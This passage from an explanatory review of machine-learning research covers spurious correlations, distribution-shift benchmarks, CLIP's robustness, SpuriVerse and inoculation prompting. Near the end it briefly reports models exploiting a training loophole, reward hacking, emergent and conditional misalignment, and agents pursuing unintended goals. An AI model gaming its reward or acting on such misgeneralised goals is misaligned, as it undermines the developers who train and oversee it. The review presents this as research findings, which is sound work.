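| As in training | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 1 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 1 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| As strong, but three times as noisy | 1 | 3 | 73.6% | 84.1% |

In the second row, a method that removed the spurious feature would look worse than ERM, even though the 6.5-point drop in accuracy makes the dataset seem like a reasonable test of robustness.

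Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that the line disappears when their conditions for exposing spurious features hold. They found that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that these datasets are misspecified. Stanford HAI reports that the team checked image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, the same collections on which specialised methods mostly failed to beat ERM. This fits Ye and colleagues' observation that research had long concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift, where the test images are of a new kind.

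Coloured MNIST contains a shift that makes colour harmful only when the −90% environment is held out. A model that follows colour is then right only 10% of the time. When either of the other two environments is held out, colour usually matches the label in one training environment and usually contradicts it in the other. Colour then agrees with only 45% or 50% of the pooled training labels, so the best rule for the training data follows shape. An ideal ERM model would score 75% on each of these two tests and 10% on the −90% test, an average of 53.3%. ERM's actual average in DomainBed was 51.5%, which combines one informative test with two uninformative ones.

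*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows the same effect by adding a fourth environment. Accuracy in the worst environment remained far from the median when the added environment was +70%, but was much closer when it was −80%, because every training set then included at least one environment with reversed colours.

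Few natural datasets contain shifts that make spurious features harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to the label. Stanford HAI describes a dataset of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that detects the tube would do well at any hospital with similar images. To reveal the problem, a test would need images of untreated patients, who have the condition but no tube.

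The evidence is less settled for text. Stanford HAI reports that spurious correlations were also a concern in CivilComments, a dataset of toxic comments, when it was put through the check. But in data from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, the correlation across models on a full CivilComments test set is 0.98, which would count as accuracy on the line.

The advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line is sensible for testing whether a method removes spurious features, but the line is an imperfect guide. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 weakens the line without changing any spurious correlation, and the example with equal reliance keeps a perfect line even though the correlation reverses. It is also somewhat circular to choose tests on which ERM fails and then find that ERM fails on them. Such tests can show which method resists a harmful spurious feature, but not how often a developer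 will meet one. The ordinary benchmarks, collected from real hospitals and camera sites, may still be better evidence of how often that happens.

### Searching for hidden failures

A shifted test set may also contain both images on which a spurious feature helps and images on which it hurts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues propose OODSelect, a method that searches existing benchmarks for the images on which it hurts. The method uses only a record of which models classified which images correctly, without any description of the images.

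The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. Each candidate test image j gets a number s_j between 0 and 1 for whether it belongs to the subset. For a chosen subset size S, the method minimises

corr(acc_ID, acc_s) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²

where acc_ID holds the models' probit-transformed in-distribution accuracies, acc_s holds their transformed accuracies on the subset, and λ enforces the size. They used 60% of the models to select the images and 20% to choose between selections, and calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

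For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The paper counts correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

| Dataset | Full test set | Correlation, full set | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
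| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS (photographs from four datasets) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The X-ray result is the most striking, because the subset contains 77% of the test images. The paper is not entirely consistent about the size of this subset's correlation, which one plot gives as −0.60, with 0.86 for the full set. The correlation is about zero at 60,000 images and back to 0.85 at 70,000. On PACS, the search found only a small subset with a barely negative correlation.

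A majority of images can have an inverse relation while the whole set has a positive one. Suppose one model scores 70% on the X-ray subset, which makes up 77% of the images, and 90% on the rest, while another scores 72% and 60%. The first model is 2 points worse on the X-ray subset but more than 5 points better overall. The example also shows a limit of the method, since a correlation near −1 can occur even when the differences in accuracy are very small.

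An image that every model classifies correctly adds the same amount to every model's score, so the search can include many such images while hardly changing the correlation. The inverse relation in a subset of 55,000 X-rays may therefore come from a much smaller group of images.

### Does the search create the effect?

An algorithm that searches thousands of images for a negative correlation might find one by chance. The best evidence against this comes from the held-out models, which would have no reason to fail on the selected images if the better models had failed on them only by chance. On the X-rays, the inverse relation still held, though more weakly, when the researchers selected images using some families of architectures and tested the result on others.

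Random subsets of the same size are a weaker control. They kept roughly the correlation of the full set, 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so a smaller test set alone does not reverse the relation. But a random subset is unlikely to behave like one that an algorithm has optimised. A stronger control would run the same search on held-out images from the *training* distribution. If the search found equally large subsets there, a shift between training and test could not explain the reversal.

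Mislabelled images are a more serious alternative explanation. In a two-class task, a model that predicts the true class 95% of the time scores 5% on images with the wrong label, while a model that does so 80% of the time scores 20%. Better models would therefore score lower on these images, and this would also be true of held-out models.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues address this by looking at the images that the most models got wrong, where the correlation was usually close to zero. They conclude that OODSelect does not confuse spurious features with general difficulty. The control is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The correlation for the 1,000 hardest X-rays is reported as 0.00, presumably because almost every model got all of them wrong, which left no variation to correlate. But it was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest Camelyon17 images from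 hospital 5.

Other results are evidence against mislabelling. For vision-language models, which classified the images without further training on these datasets, the correlation was 0.94 on the selected X-rays and at least 0.62 on the selected images from the four other datasets reported. If most of the selected labels were wrong, better vision-language models should also have scored lower. The researchers rightly warn that this does not prove such models are robust, since both sets of images may be unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data.

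The rank correlations in the table raise a separate doubt about the paper's conclusion that outliers do not drive its results. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so the inverse relation there probably depends on a few models with unusual accuracies. The conclusion seems right for the X-rays and CivilComments.

It is also hard to tell which feature is responsible. In the X-ray subset, 39% of images had no finding, compared with 38% in the full set, so the search did not simply pick one class. A category of less common pleural conditions rose from 61% to 68%, and patients' sex and race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly. These differences are clues, but none identifies what the models used, and with so many images even a small difference is statistically significant. The researchers also asked language models to describe the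 selected natural photographs and got inconsistent answers.

OODSelect therefore finds real patterns that averages hide, at least on the X-rays and CivilComments. The controls only partly support attributing those patterns to spurious features. In their published abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of test examples.

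### One shifted test may not predict another

Even a test set that exposes a spurious feature covers only some of the shifts a model may encounter. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on natural language inference with at most 128 examples, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. These are some of the accuracies for the largest models after training on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

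| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models are within 2 points of each other in-distribution and on MNLI. But OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail, which has science questions, and 20 points behind on PAWS, where sentences share most of their words but may differ in meaning. A researcher who used only one of these two tests would be wrong about which model does better on the other.

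Scores on two shifted tests can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues therefore measured accuracy at many points during fine-tuning and predicted each shifted score from the in-distribution score at the same point. They then correlated what was left over:

ρ = corr(e₁, e₂), where e_d = (actual score on test d) − (score predicted from in-distribution accuracy)

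A positive ρ means that when a model does better than expected on one test, it tends to do better than expected on the other. The results showed no overall pattern. The same two tests could have a positive ρ for one model and a negative ρ for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations.

This does not contradict accuracy on the line, because the calculation removes the part that in-distribution accuracy explains. It suggests that the remaining part, where a change in reliance on a spurious feature would show up, is specific to the test and the model. The evidence comes from one task and from models of at most 32 billion parameters. These models are also successive stages of a few training runs, a much narrower pool than Miller and colleagues used.

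A purpose-built benchmark can at least vary the shift in a controlled way. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues introduced Spawrious in 2023. It contains realistic AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background, such as beach, jungle and snow. In the one-to-one version, each breed usually appears with its own background in training and with a different one at test. In the many-to-many version, groups of breeds appear with groups of backgrounds, and the pairings switch at test. Each version has three levels of difficulty.

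Because the pairings change, a model fails at test if it follows the background instead of recognising the breeds. Spawrious therefore meets the condition that most natural benchmarks do not meet. However, its designers had to choose the spurious feature in advance. A model could learn to ignore beaches and snow behind generated dogs and still rely on chest tubes in X-rays.

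## Do large pretrained models still rely on spurious features?

Most of the networks described so far were trained on a few thousand to a few million labelled examples. Developers now often start with a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images or a large share of the public web, then fine-tune it on their own data. The pretraining data include dogs on beaches, in snow and in kitchens, so the model may represent dogs separately from beaches before fine-tuning begins.

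On the compression account, pretraining can shorten the description of a rule based on shape, so a network should adopt that rule after fewer examples. Pretraining could do the same for a rule based on a spurious feature. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that how much a fine-tuned language model uses a feature can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted from the pretrained model and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain.

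Scale seems to help on average. *Think Twice* (2023), a study of question answering, found that models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on biased features. Among models prompted without fine-tuning on the task, Flan-T5 came close to the human level of bias, but T0 relied on spurious features even more than models fine-tuned on biased data did.

### What pretraining can and cannot fix

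Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, but does not correct a bias in those data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs vary only along some directions, which span a space W. Gradient descent from starting weights w_init then ends at

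ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which excludes data that the model can classify perfectly.

Suppose colour and shape, each coded as −1 or +1, always agree in the fine-tuning data and match the label 90% of the time. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, which is ln 9, or about 2.2. If pretraining gave shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0, fine-tuning preserves that difference and the final weights are 1.6 and 0.6, so shape decides when the two conflict. If both weights started at zero, they would each end at 1.1, and a conflict would produce a tie. In Coloured MNIST, however, shape and colour conflict in about a third of the training images, so the data determine both weights and the starting weights don't affect the result.

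Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image networks. They measured how far a pretrained model's accuracy on shifted data lay above the line for models trained from scratch. When they tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint predicted the class only in training, pretrained models gained almost nothing. The models gained substantially when the test images had a new tint or were upside down. None of 55 pretrained models was more than 1.8 points above the line on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, although some were far above it on sketches.

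Since pretraining already enables a model to handle unfamiliar inputs, a small unbiased dataset may be enough for fine-tuning. For the hair-colour task in CelebA, the researchers paired 32 photographs of women with copies that differed only in hair colour. Although these 64 images included no men, CLIP fine-tuned on them was accurate and did far better in its worst group than expected from its overall accuracy. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA had little of this advantage.

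The rule has exceptions in both directions. Tu and colleagues, cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, argued that pretraining helps language models learn from the few examples that contradict a spurious correlation. This help matters because real networks, unlike the logistic model, often need many such examples. *LEVI* (2024) points out that a pretrained model's own spurious features can survive fine-tuning on clean data. In the formula above, this happens when the clean data never vary along the spurious direction, so training doesn't change the weight on that direction.

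### How much of CLIP's robustness comes from familiar images?

Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on photographs, but not for one trained on the web, which includes sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They found that it contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a common robustness test, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set.

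They then removed 8.3 million images that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Judging by networks trained on ImageNet, a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs should score only about 14%, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's advantage.

But the remaining data still included millions of other drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to separate natural images from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and cartoons. The paper used this classifier to build training sets of equal size with and without renditions, and to clean the test sets.

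| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The two studies are compatible if CLIP can combine what it learns from sketches of some objects with what it learns from photographs of others, a possibility that the 2023 paper left open. Training on many styles is a good way to build a useful model, but a high score on sketches is then weak evidence of how well the model would handle a style that was absent from its training data. Both studies test CLIP on new kinds of image, which is diversity shift, but not on images where a correlation has reversed.

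### Do better benchmark scores come from better pretraining?

Many newer methods for generalising across environments start from CLIP, so their scores may reflect CLIP more than the method. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched its representation of a caption naming the correct class. They discarded images with very low similarity scores, many of which had wrong labels, and the few with very high scores, which often contained the class name as text. They divided the rest into well-matched and poorly matched images.

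These are average accuracies over five datasets from DomainBed. The last row shows a reference model that also trained on labelled images from the test environment.

| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
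| Reference model | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Fine-tuning CLIP with ERM made it less accurate on both sets. CLIPood and MIRO, which did best, keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and add few new features that generalise.

The poorly matched images are also harder, partly because the objects in them tend to be smaller, and even the reference model does worse on them. Difficulty explains only part of the drop in performance, because CLIPood's gap to the reference model also grows, from 6.3 points on the well-matched images to 18.7 on the poorly matched ones. But about two-thirds of the larger gap comes from the wildlife photographs in one dataset, Terra Incognita. Without it, the gaps would be 0.4 and 7.6 points. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, and the specialised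 methods still beat ERM by up to 10 points on the poorly matched images.

### SpuriVerse

A web-scale model has no single training label and no list of spurious features, so it is hard to build a test like Waterbirds for it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from a model's mistakes instead. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these.

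To check each explanation, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" although the sun is visibly shining. They kept a correlation if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. This left 124 correlations, most involving objects that often occur together or one object that dominates the scene.

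Here are some of the 15 models' scores on the original questions, on the generated images that contain the misleading feature, and on a random sample of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks:

| Model | Original questions | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
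| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model scored below chance on the original questions. The researchers selected these questions from GPT-4o's errors, which makes the low scores less damning, because a question with a plausible wrong answer will mislead other models too. The scores show that models from different companies share many of the same weaknesses, but not how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

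Warnings in the prompt helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, compared with 25.0% when they asked it only to reason step by step. Describing spurious features also lowered its score on ordinary questions by about 2 points.

They also fine-tuned two open models on four fifths of the correlations and tested them on the rest.

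| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original SpuriVerse questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

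The models improve greatly on unseen correlations, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. But the models also do worse on ordinary questions, which suggests that they may have learned a new shortcut instead. In every generated training image, the most conspicuous feature points to the wrong answer, so a model could do well by learning to avoid the obvious answer, and would then fail whenever that answer is right. Both explanations fit the table. The loss on ordinary questions is also what one would expect if context is usually good evidence, as it was for blurred objects in their usual settings.

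### Models from late 2025 and after

All the models in SpuriVerse date from 2025 or earlier. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined a later generation (Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3) and found that spurious correlations persisted. Newer models have since replaced these, but they were far more capable than the models in most of the studies above.

The correlations came from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers assemble many datasets for this stage. Each is meant to teach one behaviour but also has incidental patterns of format and phrasing. For example, if the questions that call for a correction mostly share one format, a model may learn to associate that format with correction. Murray and colleagues found models that rejected true statements because of how the question was asked. They built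 one tool to search for such behaviour and another to trace it to particular training data.

Other recent papers also report that the problem persists. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three post-training methods and finds that performance often, though not always, fell as spurious correlations in the training data grew stronger. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes vision-language models as still prone to spurious correlations and proposes a way to search for them without choosing a task first.

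### Which feature wins in a language model?

Murray and colleagues' tools find an unwanted correlation after training, whereas a 2026 study tested whether one can predict beforehand which of two perfectly correlated features a language model will learn. The study used 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false. In one case, a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose was tested on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted them by language rather than by whether they were code or prose.

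The features form 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, and English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. A larger language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each passage had the intended features.

They compared fine-tuned classifiers with probes. Fine-tuning changes the language model's weights so that it outputs the right label, while a probe is a linear classifier fitted to the unchanged model's internal activations, here averaged over the passage.

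For features A and B, let D be the average log-odds with which a classifier follows A instead of B on passages where they conflict. The researchers gave each feature a strength s, much like a chess player's rating, so that

D ≈ s_A − s_B

For example, if Spanish had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the odds that the classifier follows the language should be about 148 to 1.

To test the ratings, they left out one pair at a time, re-estimated the ratings from the other pairs and predicted the missing result. The predictions had an R² of 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes, and were right about the winner in 92.4% and 96.5% of pairs, respectively. This is impressive for a single number per feature. But each feature in a left-out pair still appeared in many other pairs, so the test does not show that one could rate a new feature without running any contests.

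For probes, there is a simple explanation that comes close to doing this. Let u_A be the average change in the activations when feature A changes value, and u_B the same for B. If the two changes simply add up, a probe trained on passages where the features agree points roughly in the direction u_A + u_B. On a passage where they conflict, its score in favour of A is then

½(‖u_A‖² − ‖u_B‖²)

With lengths of 3 and 1, the score is 4, and the probe follows A. The probe follows the feature that moves the activations more, whether or not it is the one the developer intended. This is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. The explanation works less well for fine-tuning, which gave small inserted marks, such as a random string of characters, more weight than the average activations would predict.

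Leetspeak (writing "l33t" for "leet") and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect dishonest or harmful text. If the lies in the training data are also more emotional than the truths, the classifier will probably detect emotion rather than dishonesty. In one such test, the classifier was given a passage of only blatant falsehoods in a flat tone and still sorted it by tone.

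Size helped to some extent. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features became stronger, harmfulness most clearly.

Examples that break the correlation also helped. In one experiment, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations, such as English code, to the training data and labelled it by the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the other missing combination correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the difference in strength was more than about 12.7, and most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. When the researchers added fewer counterexamples, their number mattered more than their share of the dataset.

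A single rating also misses some effects. With mood and confidence, the classifier learned mood when the cheerful passages were confident, but learned confidence when they were hesitant. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every passage the same label.

### Naming the intended feature

The researchers then named the intended feature in the prompt, for instance by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. In the large majority of cases, this made the fine-tuned classifier rely more on the named feature. For a few of the strongest features, naming them made the classifier rely on them less. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for lying.

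Probe results barely changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. Naming a feature seems to change the model's answer much more than its representation of the text. A developer who cannot remove a correlation from the data may therefore have more control over a fine-tuned classifier than over a probe.

A similar effect occurs without further training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that instructions can steer which feature a model picks up from ambiguous examples in its prompt, especially in models trained to follow instructions.

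People designed the experiments in the feature-strength study, but AI systems carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The study reports a better-than-even chance that at least one of its conclusions is wrong, and about 80% confidence in the overall story. Its biggest stated concern is the generated passages. The rankings carried over to four other language models (with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning), so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation. But if those models read the same passages, a flaw in the passages would affect all of their results.

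### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also name the *unwanted* feature. Two papers introduced this method, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when using the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. Without an added instruction in the training prompts, the model learned both habits. When the prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered in English at test but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

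In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The model lost accuracy because the test data reversed this spurious correlation. An instruction during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about a different property, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

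Tan and colleagues argue that this works because the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Gradient starvation works in a similar way. If an instruction raises the probability p of a Spanish answer from 1% to 95%, the factor 1 − p in the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and the weights behind speaking Spanish change much less. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments, an easy feature starved a useful one of gradient, whereas here the developer uses the prompt to starve a feature that the model should not learn.

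This explanation predicts that the instructions that work best are those that most strongly produce the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it worked for the restaurant reviews, and correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other cases. The wording can also matter. In a test about flattering users, an instruction to behave as if the user's answer was right became much less effective when "behave" was replaced with "respond".

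The instruction does not have to describe the problem precisely. Tan and colleagues used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to reduce emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. Concept ablation fine-tuning has a similar aim, but it requires access to the network's internal representations, whereas inoculation only changes the text of the prompts.

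However, the unwanted behaviour may still appear under other prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models inoculated in this way still gave misaligned answers under some system prompts, including a harmless one. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in almost every training problem while the prompt hinted at it, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the hint. This is what a developer wants, as long as nothing in real use resembles the training prompt.

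*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) summarises later findings. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. However, Wong and colleagues found that it only partly protects against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model) during reinforcement learning. Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to the presence of a fixed prompt in training, whatever its content. The prompt's presence cannot explain the whole effect, since irrelevant instructions did much worse in tests by Wichers and colleagues.

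### The same problem in agents

An agent chooses actions instead of labels, but two goals can coincide in its training just as colour and shape do. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the two goals later diverge and the agent competently pursues the unintended one. "Goal" here means a task that fits the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent represents that task internally.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a simple grid world. An agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible.

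The researchers then tested the agent on 200-step episodes. It often destroyed every monster before the episode ended, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200, because its training had included periods without monsters.
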